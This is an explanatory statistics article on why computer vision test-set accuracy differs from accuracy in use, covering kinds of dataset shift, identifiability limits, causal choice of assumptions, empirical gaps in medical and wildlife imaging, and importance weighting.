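# Estimating the real-world accuracy of computer vision models from biased test data: importance weighting, domain adaptation and their limits

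## Why accuracy on a test set differs from accuracy in use

A computer vision model takes an image and outputs a prediction about it, such as the name of a traffic sign or the species of an animal. Developers usually score a model on a test set, a collection of images that were kept out of training and that people have labelled with the right answers. The model's accuracy on the test set is the share of those images it gets right. Buyers and regulators commonly treat this figure as a forecast of how the model will do in use. The forecast is sound if the test images are like a random draw from the images the model will be given in use. Usually they aren't, because they come from sources such as search engines, one hospital's archive, or cars that a company sent out on dry afternoons. A model can do much better on those images than on the ones a customer's camera produces.

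The most direct remedy is to collect and label images from the place where the model will be used. This can be slow and expensive, especially when a radiologist or taxonomist has to do the labelling, and it must be repeated whenever conditions change. Unlabelled images from the place of use are often nearly free. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have therefore developed methods intended to correct the test score using only the labelled test images and these unlabelled ones. Some methods give more weight to the test images that resemble those in use. Others adapt the model to the new images first, use domain adaptation theory to derive an upper limit on its error, or estimate its accuracy from the confidence scores of its predictions. All of them depend on assumptions about how the two sets of images differ.

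### Source, target and the kinds of shift

The source is the distribution that the labelled test images come from, meaning how often each kind of image, paired with its correct label, turns up during collection. The target is the distribution of images the model meets in use. Target accuracy is the share of target images the model classifies correctly, which is what anyone deploying the model wants to know. A method's estimation error is the absolute difference between its estimate and the true target accuracy, in percentage points. In the standard form of the problem, the model is fixed and only the source images have labels.

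Dataset shift is any difference between the source and target joint distributions of images and labels. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the probability of each label given the image stays the same. For example, a car that drives more at night gives its classifier more dark images, but a dark image of a stop sign still has the same correct label.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the distribution of images within each class stays the same. Suppose a hospital tests a chest X-ray classifier in summer and uses it in winter, when more patients have pneumonia. If X-rays of pneumonia look the same in both seasons, and so do X-rays of healthy lungs, only the class frequencies have changed.

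Under concept shift, the probability of a label given the image changes. A red ring around the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in France and 50 miles per hour in Britain. A model that reads French signs correctly and reports the limit in kilometres per hour will be wrong about a British sign that looks the same, and the images alone will not show why. Real changes often combine different kinds of shift. For example, a carmaker that enters a new country may meet different weather, a different balance of sign types and some familiar signs with new meanings.

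### A six-point gap

Suppose a traffic sign classifier is right on 95% of daylight images and 75% of night images. Its developers collected most of their test images during working hours, so 90% of the test set is daylight. Customers drive at all hours, and only 60% of the images in use are daylight. Suppose also that the test set and the images in use differ only in their proportions of daylight and night images.

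| | Daylight | Night | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 95% | 75% | |
| Share of the test set (source) | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Share of images in use (target) | 60% | 40% | 87% |
| Source share divided by target share | 1.5 | 0.25 | |

The test score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93%, and target accuracy is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 75 = 87%. The model is the same in both cases, and the developers have made no mistake in labelling or arithmetic. The six-point difference nearly doubles the error rate, from the 7% the developers expected based on the test set to 13% in use.

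The gap has a general form. Write s(x) for how common an image x is in the source and t(x) for how common it is in the target. The ratio r(x) = s(x)/t(x) measures how strongly the test set over-represents that image. Write c(x) for correctness, which is 1 if the model gets the image right and 0 if it does not. Source accuracy is the sum of s(x)c(x) over all images. Because s(x) equals t(x)r(x), that sum is also the average of r × c over the target. The average of r alone over the target is the sum of s(x), which is 1. Subtracting target accuracy, the target average of c, therefore gives

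test accuracy − target accuracy = mean(r × c) − mean(r) × mean(c) = Cov(r, c),

where every mean runs over the target and "test accuracy" leaves aside the luck of which particular images the developers drew. The bias of the test score is the covariance, over the target, between how over-represented an image is and whether the model gets it right.

In the example, daylight images make up 0.6 of the target. Their ratio is 0.5 above the mean of 1 and their accuracy is 0.08 above the mean of 0.87, so they contribute 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.024. Night images contribute 0.4 × (−0.75) × (−0.12) = 0.036. The sum is 0.06, the six points in the table.

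The identity is old in survey statistics. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) uses a version of it for samples from a finite population. The identity requires two conditions. First, every image that can occur in the source must have some chance of occurring in the target, since otherwise r is infinite. Studio photographs of signs on a white background would break this condition, because car cameras never capture such images. Second, correctness must mean the same thing in the source and the target, which it does not under concept shift. Defining r over pairs of image and label, instead of over the image x alone, makes the identity hold under concept shift too, but nobody can then calculate r without target labels.

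The covariance form implies that a very unrepresentative test set can still give the right score. If the classifier were right on 87% of images in any light, the excess of daylight images would not change the score. The light mix in the example can inflate the score by at most 30 points, and only if the model is right on every daylight image and wrong on every night image. The score can also be too low, as when a collector seeks out difficult images and makes the covariance negative.

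Models do not always perform worse at night, so a test set with too few night images can make a model look either better or worse than it is. Mishra and Lone (2025) collected night-time street images across India, covering 41 classes of sign, for *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*. Models trained only on daytime data did much worse on these images, and adding night images to the training data recovered the loss even when the total amount of data stayed the same. But *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a system that detects traffic signs and tracks them from frame to frame. Tested on 221,068 recorded sequences, more than 2,500 hours of driving, the system missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day, probably because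 cars went more slowly at night and each sign stayed in view for more frames. With the light shares of the running example, a test set would make this system look worse than it is, showing about 0.62% of signs missed when the rate in actual use would be 0.47%.

### Why a larger test set does not help

The covariance does not depend on the number of test images. If the developers of the sign classifier send out more cars at the same hours, 90% of the new images will again show daylight, and the score will converge on 93%.

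A larger test set does shrink the margin of error that the usual formula gives for the score. With 100 test images and a score of 93%, the conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 98% and narrowly excludes the true accuracy of 87%. With 1,000 images, it runs from about 91.4% to 94.6%. With 100,000, it is only 0.3 points wide but still about six points from the true accuracy. The interval reflects only the random error from sampling images from the source, so the developers with the largest test set are the most confident in a wrong score. Meng calls the same effect in surveys the big data paradox.

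Election polls can be checked against the actual vote. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compares state-level estimates from a large survey with the results of the 2024 US presidential election. In states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, the error in the estimate of Donald Trump's vote stayed inside the nominal interval. In states with larger samples, the error tended to fall outside it, and in those with the largest, including California and Texas, it exceeded ten standard deviations. The errors for Kamala Harris followed a milder version of this pattern. The errors fell outside the interval because it shrank as the samples grew but the bias did not. Ten standard deviations in a large sample can still be a modest number of percentage points.

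### The argument that there will never be enough images

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) makes the most sweeping use of this reasoning in computer vision, concluding that held-out test sets have little statistical foundation as a measure of real-world performance. Its argument about how people build test sets is considerably stronger than its argument about how large the resulting error can be.

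Dataset builders choose a list of classes, often fix how many images they want in each, and then fill the classes with whatever a search engine or a photographer supplies. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, in which the sampler divides the population into groups and picks units within each group by a non-random method. Quota samples have a poor record in surveys. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that a hand-picked sample of Italian towns gave unsatisfactory results for the variables its designers had not controlled. Early comparisons found quota samples about as good as random ones, but those random samples had low response rates, and later studies found that their results diverged as response rates rose.

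A developer can collect the right number of stop signs and speed limit signs and still have photographed nearly all of them by day. Adding a quota for lighting would fix that but still leave rain, dirt on the lens and camera height to chance or habit. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that, for this reason, datasets remain far from random samples even when their builders deliberately balance such factors. They allow for exceptions, such as the complete set of X-rays that one hospital takes in a year, provided nobody treats it as a sample of X-rays from other hospitals.

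For the size of the error they take a formula from Meng's work. Let N be the number of images in the target population and n the number in the test set. Let ρ be the correlation, across all N images, between an image's being in the test set and the model's getting it right. For a large population,

mean squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − n)/n × σ²,

where E[ρ²] is the average of ρ² over the ways the sample could have turned out, and σ² is the variance of correctness, equal to p(1 − p) for a model with accuracy p and therefore never above 1/4. The formula is the covariance identity in different clothes. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and (N − n)/n comes from the standard deviation of a variable that marks each image as sampled or not.

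Goldman and Tsotsos then suppose that the test set contains half of all the images in the population and that ρ is about 0.1, which is small by social science conventions. The mean squared error is at most 0.01 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/400, and its square root is 1/20, or five percentage points. A random sample of 100 images would do as well. They infer that estimating accuracy to within five points requires sampling at least half the population. For a population of 10²⁰ images, that is 5 × 10¹⁹ images, more than any test set will ever contain.

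The arithmetic for the half-sample is correct, but the conclusion about smaller samples does not follow, because ρ cannot stay at 0.1 while the population grows and the test set does not. Goldman and Tsotsos quote a limit on the mean of ρ², which is at most n/(N − n) when n is below half of N. So ρ is at most about the square root of n/N. This limit is exact for a model that is right half the time. At other accuracies the constant differs, but the limit is still proportional to the square root of n/N. For a test set of 50,000 images from a population of 10²⁰, the correlation is at most about 0.00000002. Putting 0.1 into the formula instead gives a typical error of about two million, which is impossible because two accuracies can differ by at most one.

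A correlation of 0.1 is possible only once the test set holds about 1% of all images, and at that size it is close to the largest possible. For a model with 50% accuracy, it would mean that the model gets almost every image in the test set right. Meng gives the same limit, 0.1005 for a 1% sample, and says that correlations in practice are likely to be far below such limits. He also warns readers who choose a value for the correlation to check that it is possible.

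In the running example, if the developers' preference for daylight stays the same, the test score is six points too high whether they gather half of all target images, one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. The correlation between selection and correctness would be about 0.18 in the first case, 0.018 in the second and 0.0018 in the third. It falls because the test set is a smaller part of the population, and the factor (N − n)/n rises to offset this. Developers with a milder preference, one that biases the score by two points, would have an error of about two points with ten thousand images and would not need 10¹⁹.

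*Big data, big problems* (2021), part of a dispute over large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, makes the related criticism that the correlation in Meng's framework can rise without any change in the sampling mechanism. The correlation is therefore a poor measure of how biased a collection process is, and a value from one dataset does not apply to another with a different sampling rate. The paper also points out that the framework covers only sampling bias. For images, this leaves out wrong labels, which can raise or lower a test score however well the developers chose the pictures.

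Goldman and Tsotsos give a second argument for their conclusion. Inserting the limit on ρ into the formula gives a mean squared error of at most about σ², or a typical error of up to 50 points. They rightly call this bound useless. Because it does not depend on the size of the test set, they conclude that more images cannot reduce the error. But the bound is this large because the collection process is unknown, and the actual error could be 40 points or half a point.

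Collecting more images by the same process does not remove its bias, and even a modest bias removes most of the benefit of a large sample. In the running example, a biased test set of a million images would estimate target accuracy with an error of about six points, which is typical of a random sample of about 31 target images. For the 2016 US election, Meng estimated the correlation at about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Trump, which made answers from 2.3 million voters about as informative as a random sample of 400. The test set alone is not enough to estimate the correlation, because the process selected every image in it. Estimating it requires outside knowledge of the target or of the selection process.

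How much this difference matters depends on the decision. Goldman and Tsotsos limit their claim to settings where someone must demonstrate that a failure rate is below a threshold. They cite strict thresholds, such as no more than one failure in 10⁸ driving hours for a road vehicle. A bias of a tenth of a percentage point would invalidate such a demonstration. An ecologist deciding whether a species classifier is nearer 70% or 90% accurate can tolerate a much larger bias.

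### How large the gaps are on real images

For years the standard example of this gap was ObjectNet, a test set that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet* (2019), built to avoid the biases of web photography. Photos online tend to show chairs upright, from the front, and in rooms where chairs belong. For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, the benchmark on which the tested models had trained. On these shared classes, the leading models of 2012 to 2018 performed 40 to 45% worse than on ImageNet. Some of that drop could have come from how researchers prepared the images, so *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reran six models on the 18,574 images in the shared classes, using both whole scenes and boxes drawn around the labelled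 object.

The 2019 figure no longer describes current models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) presents an image encoder, trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images, whose largest version scores 85.4% on ImageNet and 88.2% on ObjectNet's shared classes. The first score covers 1,000 classes and the second only 113, so they do not show that ObjectNet has become the easier test. But Barbu and colleagues found the shared classes slightly harder than the ImageNet average, so the difference in classes is unlikely to hide a large remaining gap. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, the same model scores 79.0%.

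Large gaps persist elsewhere, including for a detector built on a smaller version of the same encoder. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that tell AI-generated or AI-edited pictures from genuine photographs. Its test images had circulated in public: 600 fakes traced through news outlets, fact-checkers and social posts, and 638 photographs of related subjects. Of the ten purely visual detectors tested, the one that did best on earlier benchmarks averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on fakes and on photographs) across eight of them. On the circulating images it scored 60.6%, where guessing gives 50%. It still accepted 98% of the genuine photographs but caught only 23% of the fakes. All ten detectors scored lower on the circulating images than their averages on the older benchmarks.

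The 60.6% is a reason to distrust the older benchmarks, but it is a weak estimate of accuracy in any particular use. Yu and colleagues included a fake only if a source documented how its maker had produced or altered it, which favours traceable cases, and they chose the ratio of fakes to genuine photographs. Overall accuracy depends heavily on that ratio. If 1% of the images on a platform were fakes and each class otherwise looked as it does in their collection, the same detector would classify 97.5% of images correctly, nearly all of them genuine photographs, but miss more than three quarters of the fakes.

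Wildlife images allow a more controlled comparison, because researchers can hold the mix of species fixed. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested models on clear photographs from the nature-recording site iNaturalist and on pictures from automatic camera traps, asking them to choose among 96 species. The accuracy of BioCLIP, a specialist model for biology, fell from 89.0% on the iNaturalist photographs to 71.0% on the camera-trap pictures. Four small general-purpose models lost between 11.5 and 22.3 points. With only 200 images from each source, the 95% interval for BioCLIP's loss runs from 10 to 26 points. In a second comparison, the researchers drew 20 images from each source for each of 18 species. Accuracy on the multiple-choice task still fell by 9.6 to 26.2 points, and label shift cannot explain the drop because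 every species was equally common in both sets. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to blur, low light and animals only partly in the frame.

*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* is a meta-analysis of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. It finds that sensitivity, the share of real bleeds the software catches, was lower in clinical practice than in controlled validation. The mean loss was 6.6 points for research algorithms and 7.7 for commercial products, and it reached 13.4 points for commercial products on one type of bleed, the epidural haematoma. Specificity, the share of scans without bleeding that the software correctly passes, held up better. In a population with few bleeds, overall accuracy would therefore have changed much less than sensitivity.

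The size of the gap also depends on where a model is used. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) tests a group of neural networks that vote on a diagnosis from a photograph of the back of the eye. Their accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.4% on the classes shared with one outside collection, and from 92.0% to 81.5% on the classes shared with a second. A forecast for the first collection based on the 10.5-point drop on the second would have been about 15 points too high.

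## Why unlabelled real-world images do not by themselves reveal the error rate

A developer with a labelled test set and many unlabelled images from the place of use can measure how the mix of images has changed. But whether the model is right about an image depends on the correct label, which the new images lack. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several error rates fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind would not show which is correct, even if the developer had enough to know exactly how often each image and label occur together in the test set's source and how often each image occurs in the place of use. Estimating the error rate therefore requires an assumption about how labels relate to images.

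### Two error rates from the same images

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a skin lesion as melanoma if, and only if, the image looks dark. Half of the test images (the source) show melanoma and half show harmless moles. Of the melanoma images, 90% look dark, and so do 30% of the mole images. The classifier is therefore wrong on 10% of the melanoma images and 30% of the mole images, which gives a source error of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. Overall, 60% of the source images are dark. The clinic that uses the classifier has only unlabelled images, and 84% of those are dark.

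Under label shift, positives still look dark 90% of the time and negatives 30% of the time, so only a change in the class frequencies can explain the extra dark images. If a share q of the target images is positive, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84, which gives q = 0.9. The target error is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%.

Under covariate shift, dark images are as likely to be positive in the target as in the source, and the same is true of light images. In the source, dark images make up 60% of all images and dark negatives make up 15%, so the classifier is wrong on a quarter of dark images. Light images make up 40% of all images and light positives make up 5%, so it is wrong on an eighth of light images. The target is 84% dark and 16% light, so the classifier's target error is 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5% = 23%.

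| Share of all images (%) | Dark, positive | Dark, negative | Light, positive | Light, negative | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| Target under label shift | 81 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| Target under covariate shift | 63 | 21 | 2 | 14 | 23 |
| Target if every prediction is right | 84 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Target if every prediction is wrong | 0 | 84 | 16 | 0 | 100 |

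In all four target rows, 84% of the images are dark, so a developer cannot tell from unlabelled photographs which row describes the clinic, however many the clinic takes. A developer who assumes label shift will report that the model does better in the clinic than on the test set, while one who assumes covariate shift will report that it does worse. With no assumption, any error rate from 0 to 100% is consistent with the photographs. A reliable outside figure for the share of the clinic's lesions that are melanomas would rule out at least one of the two assumptions, because label shift implies 90% and covariate shift implies 65%.

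The problem can arise even when the images have not changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, point out that if source and target images have the same distribution, the images alone suggest that performance has not changed, although the labels could have changed in any way. The French and British speed limit signs are an example. If 60% of the clinic's images were dark, as in the test set, assuming either label shift or covariate shift would give an estimated error of 20%, but the true error could still be anything.

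The two assumptions can also give the same error estimate when the images do change. If only 10% of negatives looked dark, the classifier would be wrong on 10% of each class and on 10% of both dark and light images. Both assumptions would then give a target error estimate of 10% for any share of dark images between 10% and 90%. Agreement between the two estimates is therefore not evidence that either assumption holds.

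### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in Proposition 1 of *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They consider a developer who knows the full source distribution and the full distribution of unlabelled target images, and who may also make assumptions about the shift. The developer can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge and any assumptions leave exactly one possibility for p(y|x), the probability of each label given each target image.

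Target error is the average, over the target images, of the probability that the label differs from the prediction. If only one p(y|x) is possible, the developer knows every term in that average and can calculate it.

For the other direction, take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that two candidates, p and p′, both fit what the developer knows but differ on some share of the target images. Build a classifier that answers 0 wherever p gives label 1 a higher probability than p′ does, and 1 wherever p gives it a lower one. On every image where the candidates differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under p. Averaging over the target gives

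error under p − error under p′ = mean of |p(1|x) − p′(1|x)| > 0,

so the same knowledge allows two different error rates. In the melanoma example, with label shift as p and covariate shift as p′, the construction produces a classifier that calls every lesion harmless. Its error is 90% under label shift and 65% under covariate shift.

The proof shows that the accuracy of some classifier cannot be determined, but that classifier may not be the developer's. For example, if the clinic knew that 80% of its lesions were melanomas, it would know that a model that classified every lesion as a melanoma was 80% accurate, even without knowing which lesions were melanomas. Without any assumptions, however, no classifier's accuracy can be determined, because the target labels could all match its predictions or all differ from them.

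It follows directly that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). A method turns labelled source images and unlabelled target images into a number, so it must return the same number for any two targets that supply the same data. In the melanoma example, an estimate of 12% is exact under label shift and 11 points too low under covariate shift. An estimate of 17.5%, halfway between the two answers, is wrong by 5.5 points under either. Garg and colleagues accept that the corollary applies to their own estimator, which uses the model's confidence scores. They illustrate it with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions, and claim that the two assumptions give different estimates for every classifier. The corollary does not depend on this claim, which is too strong because of a sign error in the derivation. If the classes are equally common in the source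 and the classifier cuts halfway between the peaks, the two estimates are the same.

Covariate shift and label shift are popular assumptions because each leaves only one possible p(y|x) for the target images. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same as in the source, provided that every target image could also occur in the source. Under label shift, p(y|x) follows from Bayes' rule once the class frequencies are known, and the unlabelled images determine those frequencies if the classes look different enough. The equation for q would have had no unique solution if positives and negatives had looked dark equally often.

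Other assumptions can also make it possible to estimate the error rate from unlabelled images. Chen and colleagues propose sparse joint shift, in which the class frequencies and a few input features change together, while the remaining features keep their distribution given the class and the changed features. For example, a clinic might see more melanomas and also use a brighter lamp, while the distribution of lesion outlines stays the same for a given diagnosis and brightness. Label shift is the special case in which no feature changes except through the class. Chen and colleagues prove that, under sparse joint shift, the unlabelled data determine the target distribution if the unchanged features differ enough between classes, a condition that can fail once more than half of the features may shift. On real datasets with natural shifts, their method cut the error in estimated performance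 by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. To apply it to photographs, someone would first have to choose the features. Pixels are a poor choice because a new lamp alters nearly all of them at once.

### Why similar images and covariate shift are not enough

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show that domain adaptation can fail under covariate shift even when source and target images are nearly alike. In domain adaptation, an algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples and must produce a classifier that works on the target. They measure similarity with a divergence. For any two classifiers that the algorithm could choose, the proportion of images on which they disagree may differ between the source and the target. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers.

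The core of the proof is a construction in which the images are points on a line and the classifiers are cut-offs. The source consists of the odd-numbered points of a fine grid, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points. Two cut-offs disagree on an interval, and every interval holds almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the grid gets finer. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both sets, so none changes its label. But the target points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, and its error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

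The theorem extends this to any set of classifiers that is simple compared with the number of possible images. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, the target can be labelled so that covariate shift holds, the divergence is arbitrarily small, and the algorithm has an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. A companion theorem shows that covariate shift is also insufficient when the divergence is large, even if some classifier does well on both source and target. Small divergence and such a classifier are sufficient together, and the standard error bound for domain adaptation is based on this combination.

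Ben-David and colleagues also describe two tasks with identical labelled source data and identical unlabelled target data. Giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the target lowers the classifier's error rate on the target from 100% to 0% in one task and raises it from 0% to 100% in the other. The tasks differ only in their target labels, which violate the covariate shift assumption in the task where weighting fails.

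These results concern producing a good classifier, while Garg and colleagues' result concerns estimating the accuracy of a given one, and the obstacles also differ. Garg and colleagues assume full knowledge of the distributions, and their problem disappears under covariate shift with overlap, because every target image then also occurs in the source with a known label probability. The odd and even points do not overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving each missing point a very small probability would restore overlap without changing the phenomenon. Someone with full knowledge of the source could then look up the target labels, but a finite sample would almost never include the added points. The same construction also makes it impossible to estimate a model's error from samples, because a model that answers 0 everywhere has a target error of either 0 or 100%, and the data are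 the same in both cases.

Two photographs are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so a test set contains almost none of the exact images a model will meet in the real world. The covariate shift assumption is only that an image has the same label probabilities in both places, which gives no information about the labels of photographs missing from the test set. It becomes useful when combined with a further assumption, such as that similar images have similar labels. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that the total number of examples needed for adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled target examples.

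### Choosing an assumption from how the labels arose

Since the data cannot show whether covariate shift or label shift has occurred, we have to decide from what we know about how the images got their labels. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) bases this decision on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. It assumes that the process that turns a cause into its effect does not depend on how common each cause is. If the image causes the label, a change in the mix of images gives no reason to expect a change in how likely each label is for a given image, so the assumption is covariate shift. If the label causes the image, a change in class frequencies gives no reason to expect a change in how each class looks, so the assumption is label shift. The paper's example of a label causing an image is handwriting, where a person's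 intention to write a 7 produces the image. If 7s become more common, people still write them the same way, but an ambiguous stroke is now more likely to be a 7.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, test whether an image causes its label by asking if digitally editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. When a dermatologist labels a lesion as suspicious from a photograph, editing the photograph could change the label, so the image causes it. A biopsy result would stay the same, because the disease causes both the result and the lesion's appearance. In the melanoma example, biopsy labels would therefore favour the 12% estimate and visual labels the 23% estimate, even though the photographs are the same. The two figures would also mean different things, because an error against visual labels is a disagreement with dermatologists and not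 necessarily a missed cancer.

Whether label shift or covariate shift holds depends on what changed between source and target, as well as on the causal direction. Castro and colleagues point out that doctors only send a lesion for biopsy if it looks suspicious. Suppose the test set contains only biopsied lesions, but the model will be used on all lesions. The harmless moles in the test set will look more alarming than harmless moles in general, so the label shift assumption fails even though the disease causes the appearance. If the decision to take a biopsy depended only on the image, the probability of melanoma given the image would be the same for biopsied lesions as for all lesions, as covariate shift requires. But overlap would fail, because the test set would have no examples of lesions that raised no suspicion.

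The source of the labels also matters when the scanner changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations as causes of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues put scanners and protocols in a separate category, acquisition shift, where the same anatomy produces a different image. Their distinction is safer for estimating error. If a new scanner blurs small tumours until they disappear, some scans that look clear now belong to patients with cancer, so the probability of cancer given a clear scan rises. Covariate shift requires that probability to stay the same, which would happen only if the labels came from looking at the blurred scans themselves.

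Sometimes the covariate shift and label shift assumptions both hold. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that when the image fully determines the label, covariate shift is satisfied even if the label causes the image. Clear photographs of traffic signs within one country nearly meet this condition. The textbook recommends label shift methods in such cases because they work with a short list of classes instead of high-dimensional images.

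### Image tasks where neither assumption holds

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise 26 skin conditions, plus a category for everything else, on cases from 17 sites in two US states, and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They had labels for both datasets, so they could test what had changed. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points in the US data and 12.86 in the Colombian data. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US data. After adjusting for age and sex, the frequencies of three conditions still differed significantly. The images still differed after adjusting for condition as well as age and sex. One reason may be the number of photographs per case. Among women over 65 with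 one type of growth, the median was three in the US data and five in the Colombian data.

Images of the same skin condition differ between the datasets, which rules out label shift. The tests do not directly rule out covariate shift, because a change in the mix of images can also alter how often each condition occurs and how it looks. But if the condition causes the image, as Schrouff and colleagues assume, covariate shift would require the frequencies and appearances to change in exactly matching ways, and there is no reason to expect that.

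Public collections of chest X-rays provide more direct evidence against both assumptions. Their labels mostly come from software that searches radiologists' written reports. Castro and colleagues consider this case unclear, since a radiologist may also have seen blood tests. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that found nothing to suggest pneumonia but that the software labelled as pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which of four collections an X-ray came from, and it was right for 98.5% of the images. Under label shift, such a network could do no better than work out the diagnosis and name the collection that has the most images with that diagnosis. Given the paper's class counts, this strategy would be right about 43% of the time. The images within each class must therefore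 differ between collections, probably because of scanners, processing and text printed on the films.

The same result undermines the covariate shift assumption, because collections that a network can separate almost perfectly have little overlap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) stress in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that the relationship between image and label can only be compared on images common to source and target. Raw X-rays from two of these collections would provide almost nothing to compare, even if every image had a label.

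Relabelling the same images avoids that difficulty. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) measured agreement between sets of labels for X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health that other groups had labelled again. It used the F1 score, which is 100% when two sets of labels mark the same images as positive and falls with every image that only one of them marks. Agreement was as low as 10% for pneumonia. Two of the new sets of labels agreed better with each other, at 73% for lung opacity. Because the images were identical, the probability of a label given the image depends on who labelled it, which is concept shift.

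Cohen and colleagues mainly blame disagreement between radiologists, because two programs that extracted labels from the same reports disagreed on at most 2.6% of cases for any finding. This is weak evidence, since both programs can misread the same sentence in the same way. Whatever the cause, an estimate based on the original labels would not predict how often the model agrees with the radiologists at a new hospital. The problem varies by diagnosis. Models transferred best between collections for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, and worst for infiltration, a loosely defined term for cloudy areas in the lung.

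## How importance weighting corrects a test score when the weights are known

Once a developer has settled on an assumption about the shift, they can correct the test score by taking a weighted average. Each test image's weight is its group's share of the images in use divided by that group's share of the test set. In the traffic sign example, a daylight image counts as 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 of an image and a night one as 0.4/0.1 = 4 images. The corrected score is 0.9 × 2/3 × 95 + 0.1 × 4 × 75 = 57 + 30 = 87%, which is the target accuracy.

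The factors 0.67 and 4 are importance weights. An importance weight is how many times as common an image, or a summary of it, is in the target as in the source, so it is the reciprocal of the over-representation ratio r. Here the developers know the weights because they know how much their customers drive at night. Learning weights from unlabelled images adds errors, but even exact weights make the accuracy estimate less precise.

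Importance weighting comes from survey sampling, where the standard reference is Horvitz and Thompson (1952), *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. A survey weight is the inverse of the probability of selecting a given unit. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, describe it as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents, so a household picked with probability 1 in 500 stands for 500 households. Survey designers know the weights exactly when they set these probabilities themselves. Nobody sets them for a test set collected from search results or from drives chosen for convenience, so its weights depend on an assumption about what changed between the test data and real-world use.

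### Why the weighted average equals the target error

Let the loss on an image be 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so that the average loss is the error rate. Suppose first that the weights compare whole images, so that w(x) = t(x)/s(x). Under covariate shift, the expected loss on image x is the same in both places. Call it L(x). The source average of weight times loss is then

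Σ s(x) × [t(x)/s(x)] × L(x) = Σ t(x) × L(x) = target error,

because s(x) cancels. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives this derivation for any function of the image, not only the loss. One set of weights therefore serves for every model and every score that a developer wants to compare.

The weights do not have to compare whole images. Let z be any summary of an example, such as its pixels, the features a neural network computes from it, a recorded attribute like the time of day, or its correct class. Write s(z) and t(z) for how common each value of z is in the source and the target, and let w(z) = t(z)/s(z). Write L_s(z) and L_t(z) for the model's average loss on source and target images with that value. Then

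source average of w(z) × loss = Σ s(z) w(z) L_s(z) = Σ t(z) L_s(z) = Σ t(z) L_t(z) = target error.

This requires two conditions, overlap and stable loss. Overlap means that every value of z that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. Without it, there are no source images from which to estimate some terms of Σ t(z) L_s(z). Stable loss means that L_s(z) = L_t(z), that is, the model does equally well on source and target images with the same z. The developer can then replace the unknown target loss with the measured source loss.

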